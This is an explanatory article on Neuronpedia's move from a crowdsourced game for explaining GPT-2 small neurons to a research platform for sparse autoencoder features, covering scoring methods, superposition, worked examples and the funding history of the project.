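# Neuronpedia's change from a GPT-2 neuron game to a sparse autoencoder explorer

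## How the neuron game worked

Neuronpedia is a public website for studying the inner workings of language models, programs that write text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. This work is part of interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work by examining their insides as well as their answers. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded several apps, launched the site in the summer of 2023 as a game. It showed players one neuron, a small component of a model, at a time, and they tried to describe what the neuron responded to. In early 2024 Lin, working with the researcher Joseph Bloom, closed the game and rebuilt the site as a research tool for features, a different kind of component that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, picks out of a model's internal activity. In late 2026 Neuronpedia returned to neurons on a far larger scale.

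### The model and its neurons

The game used GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model was very limited by 2023 standards, but Lin could run it on ordinary processors without renting expensive graphics chips.

GPT-2 small reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token, the model keeps a list of 768 numbers called the residual stream, which twelve layers update in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (or feed-forward) part, which works on one token at a time. Both parts read the residual stream and add their results back to it. After the last layer, the model turns the 768 numbers into probabilities for the next token.

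The neurons are in the MLP parts, with 3,072 in each layer and 36,864 in the whole model. For each token, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a fixed curve to get a single number, its activation. The layer then multiplies the neuron's fixed output pattern by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Training sets the weights, so nobody chooses what a neuron responds to, and no labels record it. The usual first step in finding out is to run a lot of text through the model and look at the snippets where the neuron's activation is highest, called its top activations.

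### From an OpenAI paper to a game in three weeks

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to automate this job in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. A scoring procedure then graded the explanations, and most scored poorly. OpenAI conceded in its announcement, which has the same title, that GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than humans did. Some researchers who discussed the paper suggested giving the job to the public through a game like Foldit, in which players fold proteins.

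Lin had recently left a startup and asked 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, what to work on. It introduced Lin to William Saunders, who gave informal advice on tools that might help safety research. The paper by Bills and colleagues credits Saunders with devising the scoring method that Lin's game would use to grade its players. The first prototype was a plain reference site where visitors browsed random neurons. Lin built the game on top of it and had something to show three weeks after starting. The data and tools came from OpenAI's project and from Neuroscope, a site by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that shows the top activations of each neuron in a range of models.

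Lin announced the beta in July 2023 on LessWrong, a forum read by many AI safety researchers, and asked people not to share the link yet. The game's stated aims were to increase understanding of AI so that people could build it more safely, and to get the public interested in AI safety. In Lin's long-term vision, millions of people would play daily, as they do crosswords or Wordle, with contests and national leaderboards. Companies would post new versions of their models as "campaigns", and researchers would use players' answers to make the models more predictable. Lin also listed ways the project could fail, including that neurons might be the wrong unit to explain.

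Some readers doubted the game's research value from the start. On Manifund, a site where grant-makers fund projects in public, the commenter Anton Makiievskyi enjoyed the game but could not see how naming neurons helped safety, and asked why the network could not write the explanations itself. Lin replied that GPT-4 already did, but that its explanations "aren't great", so the site wanted human ones. On safety, Lin said that developers who found, for example, a neuron or group of neurons for violent actions could try to reduce its influence, at the risk of damaging something else. Lin also thought that the way people arrived at a good explanation might itself be useful data. These hopes were about models larger than GPT-2 small.

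### One round of play

A round began with a neuron from layer 6, the only layer in the first campaign. The neuron was the "puzzle", and the "clues" were its top activations, shown as short passages of text with the strongly activating tokens marked. Any existing explanations, from GPT-4 or earlier players, appeared below the clues. The player could vote for one of these explanations, write a new one, or skip. Then the next neuron came up.

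Players earned a point for skipping, which one early tester found silly. Lin reasoned that players who got points only for voting would start voting for bad explanations. Several testers also worried that seeing an existing answer would bias their own. Lin showed it to reduce duplicates, since two near-identical entries ("banana" and "bananas") could split the vote and let a worse explanation win. An advanced mode showed each explanation's author and score, and let players test a guess by typing their own text and seeing how the neuron responded.

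The more devoted players left precise observations on Neuronpedia's comment pages that a casual visitor glancing at a few snippets would probably not have made. One player described a "limited set of compound adjectives", such as laid-back, sold-out and grown-up. Another found a neuron that responded to abbreviations in governmental and trade contexts, at the first token after an open bracket.

### How the score worked

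A new explanation got a score within the same session. Neuronpedia's notes on its scoring code describe a thin wrapper around the OpenAI method, which runs as follows:

1. The server collects the neuron's 20 top-activating texts, each 64 tokens long, with the real activation on every token.
2. A large language model, the simulator, gets the player's explanation and the texts without the activations. (The notes name GPT-4 as the simulator in one place and an older OpenAI model in another.)
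3. The simulator predicts, for each token, how strongly a neuron fitting that explanation would respond. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the scale in OpenAI's original as whole numbers from 0 to 10.
4. The server computes the correlation between predicted and real activations, and that number is the score.

The correlation is the ordinary Pearson coefficient. In OpenAI's code, as Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sets it out, the sums run over all tokens of all the texts together. With $a_t$ for the real activation on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ for the predicted one, and a bar for the average:

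$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real values, and 0 means no linear relation. A five-token text with invented numbers is enough to see it work. Suppose GPT-4 has proposed "fast animals" and a player proposes "animals running":

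| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "fast animals" | Predicted from "animals running" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| leopard | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| sprints | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| past | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| us | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 2, so their deviations from the average are −2, 2, 4, −2 and −2. The "fast animals" predictions also average 2, with deviations −2, 6, 0, −2 and −2. Multiplying the deviations token by token and adding the products gives 4 + 12 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 24. The squared deviations add up to 32 for the real values and 48 for the predictions, so the score is 24 / √(32 × 48), or about 0.61. The simulator predicted activity on the right two words but gave the animal the higher value, while the neuron responds more to the sprinting.

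"Animals running" scores exactly 1 even though each of its nonzero predictions is 1.5 times the real value, because correlation measures how well the pattern matches and ignores scale. This suits the game, since a player can't know whether a neuron's activations peak at 6 or at 60 and has no reason to care.

Most explanations scored far below 1. GPT-4's explanations in the OpenAI work averaged about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more. Scores also fell in deeper layers. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that the average in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL was 0.147. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the pipeline with a cheaper simulator. With GPT-4 as the explainer, they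 got scores of about 0.12 on randomly chosen neurons with each of the five prompt formats they tried.

A later comparison made clearer how low that is. OpenAI's usual test set for a neuron mixed five top-activating texts with five random ones. On 400 of these neurons, Chen tried a rule that predicts activity throughout the five top texts without using the explanation. The rule averaged 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions averaged 0.160.

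The game's scores are not on the same scale as any of these because its scorer used only top-activating texts. It used no random texts, where an overly broad explanation could wrongly predict activation, though each 64-token text still had many tokens on which the neuron was inactive.

### What a score cost

The simulator had to make a prediction for each of 1,280 tokens, and OpenAI charged for each call. At launch, Lin put the price at about $0.24 per score and was paying for scoring, hosting and servers out of personal savings. The site therefore capped new explanations at three per player per day. Testers reached the cap just as they were getting interested, and Lin soon raised it to ten. One tester offered to keep writing explanations past the limit without scores and have them judged by votes, and Lin added a way to save drafts for later.

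At $0.24 per score, scoring one attempt for each of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons would have cost about $8,850, and the game depended on people making several attempts per neuron. The scoring notes later listed a price of $0.30, which raises the total to about $11,060. Scoring each GPT-2 XL neuron once at $0.24 would have cost close to $74,000, and Lin hoped companies would one day upload even larger models.

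Austin Chen, a grant-maker on Manifund, gave $2,500 for work already done, and estimated that three or four weeks of engineering at that quality would cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. Chen admired the site but had only a weak sense of whether it would be useful for technical safety work. If spent entirely on scoring, the grant would have covered about 10,400 scores at $0.24 each. Lin then won another $25,000 from a funder that the Manifund comments call "EV". This is probably the three-month grant from an effective altruism fund that Lin said was about to run out in October 2023. By 9 February 2024 all of the money was gone, and Lin was again paying for the site personally.

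### The role-playing version

In October 2023 Lin presented version 1.0 on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly in place of the final report the funder had asked for. The word puzzle had become a pixel-art role-playing game with levels, equipment and potions. In Explain Mode players did the original task. In Dig Mode they checked whether other people's explanations were accurate and earned "Bones", a currency they could spend in the shop on things like colourful hats for their character and its pet. The game had a leaderboard and ran on phones. By then it included some sparse autoencoder features as well as neurons.

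Dig Mode was meant to address a weakness in the automatic score, which often did not reflect the context around a token. If enough people verified an explanation, their verdicts could replace the simulator's score. Lin had not yet connected the two modes, though, so digging did not affect the score players saw in Explain Mode.

Lin wrote openly that the two aims from the launch now conflicted. A game meant only to keep people playing can offer thousands of easy puzzles, and Wordle's definite answers make winning feel fair. A neuron may have no right answer, or none that anyone finds, in which case the result looks arbitrary. Easy neurons would have kept players happy, but researchers had less to learn from them.

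### What the players produced

Lin published three sets of figures, which count different things. By October 2023, the beta had brought in more than 3,000 explanations from players, over half of which scored above GPT-4's, along with more than 500 votes and more than 2,000 verified explanations. Lin's early 2024 update on Manifund reported about 20,000 explanations and 10,000 "digs". A year later, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) put the total at "over 10,000 user-submitted explanations", half of them scoring higher than GPT-4's. The figure of 20,000 does not separate players' explanations from machine-written ones, which may be why it is so much larger than the later total.

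That is a lot of work for a volunteer project. Lin also hoped to train models on the scored explanations until they could explain neurons accurately by themselves, but the retrospective mentions no such model.

Beating GPT-4 meant only that the simulator predicted a neuron's top activations better from the player's explanation than from GPT-4's. When this happens thousands of times, it is decent evidence that people saw patterns GPT-4 had missed, and it fits OpenAI's finding that humans explained neurons better. But if GPT-4's explanations were as weak here as on GPT-2 XL, a player could beat them with an explanation that still accounted for little of what the neuron did.

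The "over half" figure also does not mean over half of the neurons, because people mostly wrote new explanations where GPT-4's looked wrong. If they thought the existing explanation was right, they voted for it. Some players also kept rewording their explanations until the score went up, so they were partly learning which phrasings worked well with the simulator. One apologised in the comments for "spamming answers" while testing which phrasing scored better, and another had replaced a slightly better answer because the site did not show it beating GPT.

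Even explanations with high scores were often wrong or incomplete. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) sampled 300 of the GPT-2 XL explanations that had scored 0.8 or more and tested them on new sentences. The neurons responded in 64% of the cases where the explanations implied they should, and the explanations covered only half of the cases where the neurons were active. The score also covers only what activates a neuron, not its effect on the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the same explanation would score equally well either way.

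Losing to GPT-4 was no more conclusive. One player complained, "The correct answer got a very low ranking". Others called their neuron a mess and gave up looking for a single answer.

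## Why single neurons were hard to explain

The players who called their neurons a mess had probably run into polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A neuron that responds to only one thing is monosemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Players had to describe each neuron in a short phrase, and no short phrase accurately covers all four.

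### Three concepts in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed it happening in very small networks trained on artificial data. An invented example with two neurons is enough to see the idea. Suppose a model has to keep track of three concepts, and each one produces a fixed pattern of activations:

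| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Tax forms | 0 | 1 |
| Korean | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Each row is a direction, a weighted combination of neurons that stands for one concept. Neuron 1 responds to cats and Korean, and neuron 2 responds to tax forms and Korean, so both are polysemantic. To check for Korean, a later layer can multiply the two activations by 0.6 and 0.8 and add the results. Korean text gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Tax forms give 0.8 and cats give 0.6, though both should give 0. This unwanted signal is called interference, and the model can remove it by ignoring totals of 0.8 or less.

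That stops working when cats and tax forms appear together, because at strengths of 0.6 and 0.8 they produce exactly the same activations as Korean text. Superposition is therefore useful only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent and two rarely appear together. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were common, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

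Language models seem to do this too. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found three neurons in one layer of a real model that all respond to "social security". Each also responds to many other phrases, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else observed. The researchers also warn against relying on top activations. One neuron responds to a wide range of phrases, but in 16 of its top 20 texts it was responding to the same fragment of similar German words. For neuron 1 in the table, a player who saw only the strongest snippets might likewise see only cats.

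*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that even when a model has enough neurons, the directions that represent concepts may be rotated relative to them. A model with two concepts and two neurons could still use both neurons for each concept.

### Objections in the launch thread

In the launch post, Lin wrote that the project might fail because neurons were the wrong "unit", and suggested that groups of neurons might be the right one. Several commenters thought using the wrong unit was the main risk. Nanda, whose Neuroscope data the game used, called superposition a "pretty insurmountable problem" for this kind of project, but did not think it would make the site fail.

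A commenter named Adam, who was building a similar tool for the residual stream, had a different objection. Two neurons can respond to similar-looking tokens but do completely different jobs, and their top activations won't show the difference. Telling them apart requires knowing what each neuron reads from the residual stream and what it writes back. Adam's first puzzle had a machine-written explanation, "expressing personal emotions or feelings", which clearly didn't fit, but Adam couldn't come up with a better one. Another player guessed that the neuron had to do with articles and possessives.

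Adam's objection would apply even if every neuron were monosemantic. OpenAI's example of a neuron for full stops responds to one thing, but its function is still unclear. The objection also applies to directions if a site shows only the text that activates them. But Adam hoped that most of the residual stream could be understood as directions, which would then help explain the neurons that read and write them.

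Hoagy Cunningham, a researcher working on such methods, proposed using directions instead of neurons as the unit and offered to produce a set for layer 6, which players were working on. Cunningham said the directions were easier to interpret than neurons but did not account for everything in the activations. Logan Riggs, a collaborator, advised waiting for better-established sets. Lin told Cunningham that moving beyond neurons was a high priority.

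### Workarounds for neurons with several meanings

Other suggestions kept the neurons but allowed each to have more than one meaning. One tester wanted a symbol to separate meanings, and imagined a neuron for both the letter c inside words and towns near Berlin. Lin thought the word "or" would be enough, because the scorer would take both meanings into account. But a neuron with four or five meanings would need an unwieldy explanation, and players could resubmit the same list in a different order. Separate explanations would avoid these problems, but players would have to vote for several, and the game moved on after one vote. Nanda suggested a button for marking a neuron as "a polysemantic mess".

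The button was probably the most useful of these ideas for research. A skip might mean that the player was bored, but researchers could have used "mess" votes to find neurons that people could not explain. An "or" explanation could be accurate and score well without separating the concepts. For example, neuron 1 in the table does respond to "cats or Korean", but someone who sees an activation of 0.6 can't tell which of them is present, and the explanation gives no reason to look at neuron 2.

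*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) later automated the idea of giving each neuron several explanations. The system breaks a draft explanation into separate conditions, groups similar ones, and rewrites the explanation for each group according to its score. It found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and two or three in two smaller models. Average scores were between 0.39 and 0.66. These can't be compared with the roughly 0.15 that GPT-4's explanations scored in 2023, because each new explanation has to account for only one group of texts, which is an easier task. Both versions of the system in the main experiment used the splitting step, so the experiment shows that rewriting raised scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 but gives little evidence about the effect of splitting.

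The tester who wanted a separating symbol also suggested switching to a model trained to avoid polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues tried to build such a model and concluded that the approach could not work for language models. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain this with a model whose single neuron is either on or off. The text contains four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model is always right in A but has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts, so the average penalty is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model has to guess between two tokens in every context, so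 the average penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. This lower penalty means that training favours the polysemantic neuron.

### Flaws that a better unit would not fix

Lin's October 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum listed polysemanticity as one of several flaws in the game. Another was that the score often didn't account for context. If a neuron's top activations are on the word "cat" in "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best explanation is "cat with a color before it", but "the word 'cat'" would often score higher.

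The scorer probably contributed to this because it relied on top-activating texts, which might never include a sentence with a plain "cat", on which the neuron did not activate. A perfectly monosemantic feature for cats after colour words would have had the same problem. Lin was working on a model trained specifically for scoring, and one player suggested checking explanations with fixed text patterns.

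The game had no right answers, which made its results feel unfair. This problem is more closely tied to polysemanticity, because players are more likely to agree on what a unit responds to if it responds to one recognisable thing. Such units would not have removed the conflict between fun and usefulness.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on recordings of a model's activations, leaving the model itself unchanged. It tries to rebuild each recording from a small number of active units. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give a simple version. For MLP layers, it works in two steps on the list of activations $x$ for one token:

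1. The encoder computes an activation for each unit. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with 0 (the ReLU function): $c = \text{ReLU}(M_e x + b)$.
2. The decoder multiplies each unit's direction $f_i$ by the unit's activation $c_i$ and adds everything up, which gives the rebuilt list: $\hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$.

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make this loss as small as possible:

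$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original and rebuilt lists. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the units' activations multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ that the researchers choose. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.

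In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder with three units can recover all three concepts. Its unit for Korean could compute 3 times neuron 1 plus 4 times neuron 2, minus 4. Korean text then gives 1.8 + 3.2 − 4 = 1, tax forms give 0, and cats give −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The autoencoder could also rebuild Korean text perfectly by setting a cat unit to 0.6 and a tax unit to 0.8, but those activations add up to 1.4 instead of 1, so the penalty would be larger. A separate unit for Korean therefore lowers the loss, as long as cats and tax forms rarely appear together.

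The units, usually called features, come without labels, so someone still has to work out what each one responds to. Bricken and colleagues tested whether this was easier than with neurons. They trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. One of the researchers then rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, using samples from across the whole range of activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable and 0 meant the rater could not form a guess. The gap is large, though this was a small study of a very small model.

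A sparse description may not be the one the model uses. When Cunningham and colleagues varied $\alpha$, sparsity traded off smoothly against accuracy, and no point stood out as correct. Their features also lost information. When they replaced one layer's activations in a small model with a version rebuilt from the features, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

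The features in the October 2023 version of the game came from Cunningham, Riggs and Aidan Ewart. Only about 3,000 of them ever activated, and about 800 of those did so rather weakly. Lin found the features less polysemantic than neurons and blamed the small number of active ones on a lack of computing power and time. Dead features were also a common problem in the MLP layers that Cunningham and colleagues studied. In an autoencoder with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret, leaving fewer usable features than neurons.

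### Lin's test of 325,000 directions

OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoder for GPT2 small* soon provided a much larger set, with 32,768 features for each of the model's 12 layers. Lin counted about 325,000 active ones. The version Lin loaded dates from December 2023, according to Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small*, and works on the neurons' own activations. Each feature, which Lin called a "direction", is therefore a combination of neurons in one layer. On 31 January 2024, Lin's *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions* compared neurons with directions using Neuronpedia's new search tool, which runs a text through GPT-2 small and lists the neurons or directions that respond most strongly.

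Lin first looked for the colour red. Searching for "red" alone brought up a direction that responded to those three letters anywhere, including inside "Credentials". Lin found a better match by searching for "My favorite color is red.", which brought up a direction in layer 1 whose top activations were all on the colour. This direction also responded, more weakly, when Lin replaced "red" with "crimson", so it didn't depend only on the spelling.

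The best neurons that came up were mostly about colours in general, and Lin found none for red alone. These neurons were less specific than the direction, but the things a colour neuron responds to are still related. Lin could not find a direction that responded to all colours.

Lin then searched with a one-sentence summary of the *Odyssey* and checked the top 25 results. A result counted as a match if the token that activated it most in the sentence was also its usual top token. Only 4 of the 25 neurons matched, and most of those responded to unrelated tokens as well. All 25 directions matched, if "insight" counts as a match for "insights". Lin repeated the search one layer at a time, with these numbers of matches out of 25:

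| Layer | Neurons | Directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 17 | 25 |
| 1 | 14 | 23 |
| 2 | 14 | 22 |
| 3 | 7 | 19 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 9 | 15 |
| 6 | 17 | 18 |
| 7 | 14 | 19 |
| 8 | 13 | 12 |
| 9 | 13 | 13 |
| 10 | 3 | 15 |
| 11 | 3 | 7 |

Over all 12 layers, directions matched 68% of the time and neurons 44%. Lin wrote that directions were better in every layer, but neurons led by one match in layer 8 and tied with directions in layer 9. In layer 6, where the game had started, the difference was one match.

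The result of 4 against 25 exaggerates the difference between neurons and directions. In the search across all layers, 22 of the 25 strongest directions came from layer 0. Neurons had their highest activations in layers 10 and 11, where they matched worst, so the search was probably comparing late neurons with early directions. Within layer 0, the score was 17 against 25.

Even the layer-by-layer figures come from one sentence and one judge, who knew which results were which. There were also about nine times as many directions as neurons, so a close match for any given word was more likely among the directions. The matching rule also favours units that respond to a particular token, whatever it means. The "Credentials" direction would have met this rule on any text about the colour red.

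The rule may also underrate directions in later layers, where Lin was puzzled to see them do worse. One of Lin's favourites, in layer 7, responded to story synopses, which matching single tokens can't measure properly. Cunningham and colleagues had seen a similar decline in another model, where their features scored far better than the alternatives in early layers but hardly better in the last one. They suggested that autoencoders might work less well there, or that later features are more complex and easier to explain by their effect on the output. OpenAI had also trained its autoencoder on only about 64 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion data points for their one-layer model and found that more data made features sharper.

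Top activations could also be misleading for directions. All 20 stored examples for one direction activated on the word "love", so GPT-4 explained the direction in terms of that word. When Lin changed the word to "like", the direction did not activate, but it did activate on "hate". Lin guessed that the direction was about intense feelings, and planned to generate less repetitive examples.

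## What the pivot posts said and what was built

On 2 February 2024, two days after Lin published the test of OpenAI's directions, Bloom (2024) released twelve autoencoders that anyone could download, which provided another large set of directions. The release was described in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Bloom was then in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, with Nanda as one of two mentors.

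Bloom's set, unlike OpenAI's, works on the residual stream, so each feature is a direction in the stream's 768 numbers. Bloom chose the residual stream because it holds the sum of all the earlier layers' outputs, which might help researchers see how later features are built from earlier ones. Each autoencoder has 24,576 features, or 32 for each number in the stream, and the whole set has 294,912.

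Autoencoder 0 in Bloom's results works on the residual stream before the first layer, autoencoder 1 after the first layer, and so on:

| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features that ever activate | Loss with rebuilt activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.2 | 99.2% | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 14.7 | 98.4% | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 98.1% | 80.0% | 3.37 |
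| 3 | 25.8 | 97.0% | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 33.1 | 95.8% | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 94.9% | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 6 | 49.7 | 93.9% | 100% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 57.3 | 93.1% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 65.5 | 92.6% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 71.1 | 92.1% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 53.8 | 91.1% | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59.2 | 93.3% | 100% | 3.57 |

Even the most active autoencoder uses about 71 of its 24,576 features on an average token. Few features are dead, whereas dead features had been a serious problem in the small set used in the October 2023 game. The last column shows how well GPT-2 small predicts text when the rebuilt numbers replace the real ones at that point in the model. It gives the loss, which is the logarithmic training penalty averaged over tokens, so lower is better. The unchanged model scores about 3.3. The worst result, 3.57, corresponds to a perplexity of about 36, compared with 27 for the unchanged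 model.

Readers disagreed about how good this was. One commenter pointed out that a rise of 0.3 was roughly the gap between two models in another family, Pythia, one with about seven times as many parameters as the other. Another replied that the comparison was rough because the two families use different test texts and split text into tokens differently. The first commenter also expected the errors to add up if researchers used several autoencoders at once, which Bloom had not tried, and doubted that features with this much error were the quantities the model computes with. Arthur Conmy, Bloom's other mentor, wrote in the same thread that explaining a narrow task or monitoring a model doesn't require near-perfect reconstruction. Bloom proposed changing "pretty good" to specify that he meant by the standard of earlier attempts.

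A second problem turned up when a commenter tried to reproduce the figures and got a loss of 5.95 instead of 3.33 for autoencoder 1, which would make it nearly useless. Riggs found that the results differed because Bloom had trained and tested on texts of 128 tokens, while the commenter had used longer ones. On short texts the results matched. Neuronpedia's configuration page for one of the autoencoders, *2-RES-JB*, still lists a context size of 128 tokens. A sentence or two fits well within that limit, but results for long documents are unreliable.

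### An upload nobody had asked for

Lin added the first 3,000 or so features for each of the twelve layers to Neuronpedia without waiting to be invited. Lin then told Bloom in a comment on Bloom's post, writing, "I hope you don't mind". Lin had not known how to cite the set, so had named it RES-JB, for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom". Visitors could already write explanations for these features and get them scored. One explanation of a Star Wars feature had scored 96 out of 100.

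The person who replied welcomed Neuronpedia's focus on autoencoder features and predicted that it would go "much better than neuron interpretability". This was almost certainly Nanda, since Lin's funding page lists a "comment by Neel Nanda" among the links about this upload. The prediction fits the doubts about neurons that Nanda had raised when the game launched, but it was untested and came from a mentor of the person who had made the features.

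The full set of 294,912 soon followed. Lin then announced on the Manifund funding page, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, that Neuronpedia was "fully pivoting" to a tool for researchers and "sunsetting previous gamification goals". Lin asked for $250,000 to run the site for a year. Of that, $90,000 was for taxes, $3,000 to $5,000 a month was for servers and databases, and the rest was for contractors and living costs. Lin was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming, design and support alone.

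The request's reason for the change was that automatic methods were producing more data than a researcher without good engineers could handle. Lin and Bloom wanted to provide that engineering for everyone. Lin also set targets that others could check: two technical notes during 2024, each with three case studies of how the site had sped up research.

The money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks, and it covered one year. *May 2023 to March 2024*, the fund's report for this period (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), doesn't discuss the grant, but it gives Zhang's impression that work on sparse autoencoders was among the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability in 2023. Zhang was not an expert in the field. The fund had also paid for Cunningham and Riggs's work. Lin's new project was probably easier for the fund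 to support than a game whose backer on Manifund had been unsure of its value for safety. The fund was planning to raise its standard for interpretability grants because other funders had become interested.

### The argument for a shared platform

On 25 March 2024 Lin and Bloom published the formal announcement, *Announcing Neuronpedia*, on LessWrong (Lin and Bloom, 2024). They argued that before researchers can learn much from an autoencoder's many thousands of features, someone has to collect, store and display examples for each one, write explanations and keep track of what people have noticed. In their view, this was already hard for GPT-2 small and would get harder with larger models and more autoencoders, and each research group would have to build the same tools again.

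Lin and Bloom compared this with biology, where researchers share large databases of genes, proteins and traits. Bloom had trained in computational biology and worked with drug companies on their data. In the February post, Bloom had likened sparse autoencoders to DNA sequencing, which doesn't cure a disease by itself but lets researchers find some treatments they otherwise couldn't.

The comparison is a good argument for shared storage and tools but a weaker description of the data. A genome exists independently of the sequencer, while the features depend on choices such as the number of units and the strength of the sparsity penalty. Bloom recognized this and, in the discussion of the February post, suggested training many autoencoders on the same model to see whether they found the same features, as biologists repeat a sequencing run. The post also included a stricter test. If a sequencer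 were so inaccurate that the DNA did not work when put back into a bacterium, nobody could be sure that the sequencer worked. By that test, the rise in loss was a warning sign.

In the announcement, Lin and Bloom based their case entirely on the needs of people who had already chosen to work with features. They did not argue against neurons, although they had criticisms to draw on, including Lin's January test. They mentioned neurons once in the summary, as what the site "previously focused on". They wrote for readers who already knew about sparse autoencoders and referred everyone else to the introductions of research papers.

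### What researchers could do on the site

By the time of the announcement, Neuronpedia had more than 600,000 feature dashboards, a little under half of them for Bloom's features. Another set, by Connor Kissane and a colleague, came from the output of the model's attention layers, which the neuron game had never covered.

The dashboards followed a design by Anthropic, the AI company where Bricken and colleagues worked, which Callum McDougall had recreated as free software. They show a feature's top activations, as the game did, but also its effect on the model's output. One feature in Bloom's layer 2 set, for instance, responds to the word "President" and makes the first names of presidents more likely to come next. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, describes a standard way to calculate this effect. Let $f$ be the feature's direction and $W_U$ the matrix that the model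 uses after its last layer to turn the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. The product

$$W_U f$$

then has one number per token, and the tokens with the highest numbers are the ones the feature promotes most directly.

This partly answers Adam's objection in the launch thread that two units can respond to similar text but do different jobs. Two features with the same top activations could have quite different lists of promoted tokens. But the calculation leaves out the layers between the feature and the output, so it is likely to be more informative for a feature in layer 10 than for one in layer 2.

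Visitors could also test a feature on their own text. Lin and Bloom considered this crucial because top activations can mislead, as Lin had found with the "love" direction. *Announcing Neuronpedia* demonstrates such a test on a layer 9 feature that seemed to be about Star Wars. The feature activated on the names in a new sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine. A test like this can quickly expose a bad explanation, but one success is weaker evidence, since the feature might respond to science fiction in general or to unusual names. The tester would have to try those too.

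The search tool from Lin's January test now covered Bloom's roughly 300,000 features as well. Visitors could filter the results by layer or token, or rank features by their total activation over several tokens. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model than GPT-4, had written explanations for Bloom's features, and visitors could browse the explanations on a map that placed similar features close together. Lin and Bloom admitted that the explanations were "not currently amazing".

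The remaining tools were for sharing. Every feature had its own web address, and users could bookmark features, comment on them and collect them in public lists. Programmers could download the data for any feature. Researchers who had trained their own autoencoders could request hosting through a short form. Bloom estimated that hosting would take one or two weeks, because the two of them still did it by hand.

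Lin and Bloom expected to delete some of what they built. They wrote that nobody knew which tools would be useful, so they would release tools quickly and drop those that failed. Their example was a display built to test one hypothesis, which researchers would no longer need once they had settled the question.

### "What if SAEs suck?"

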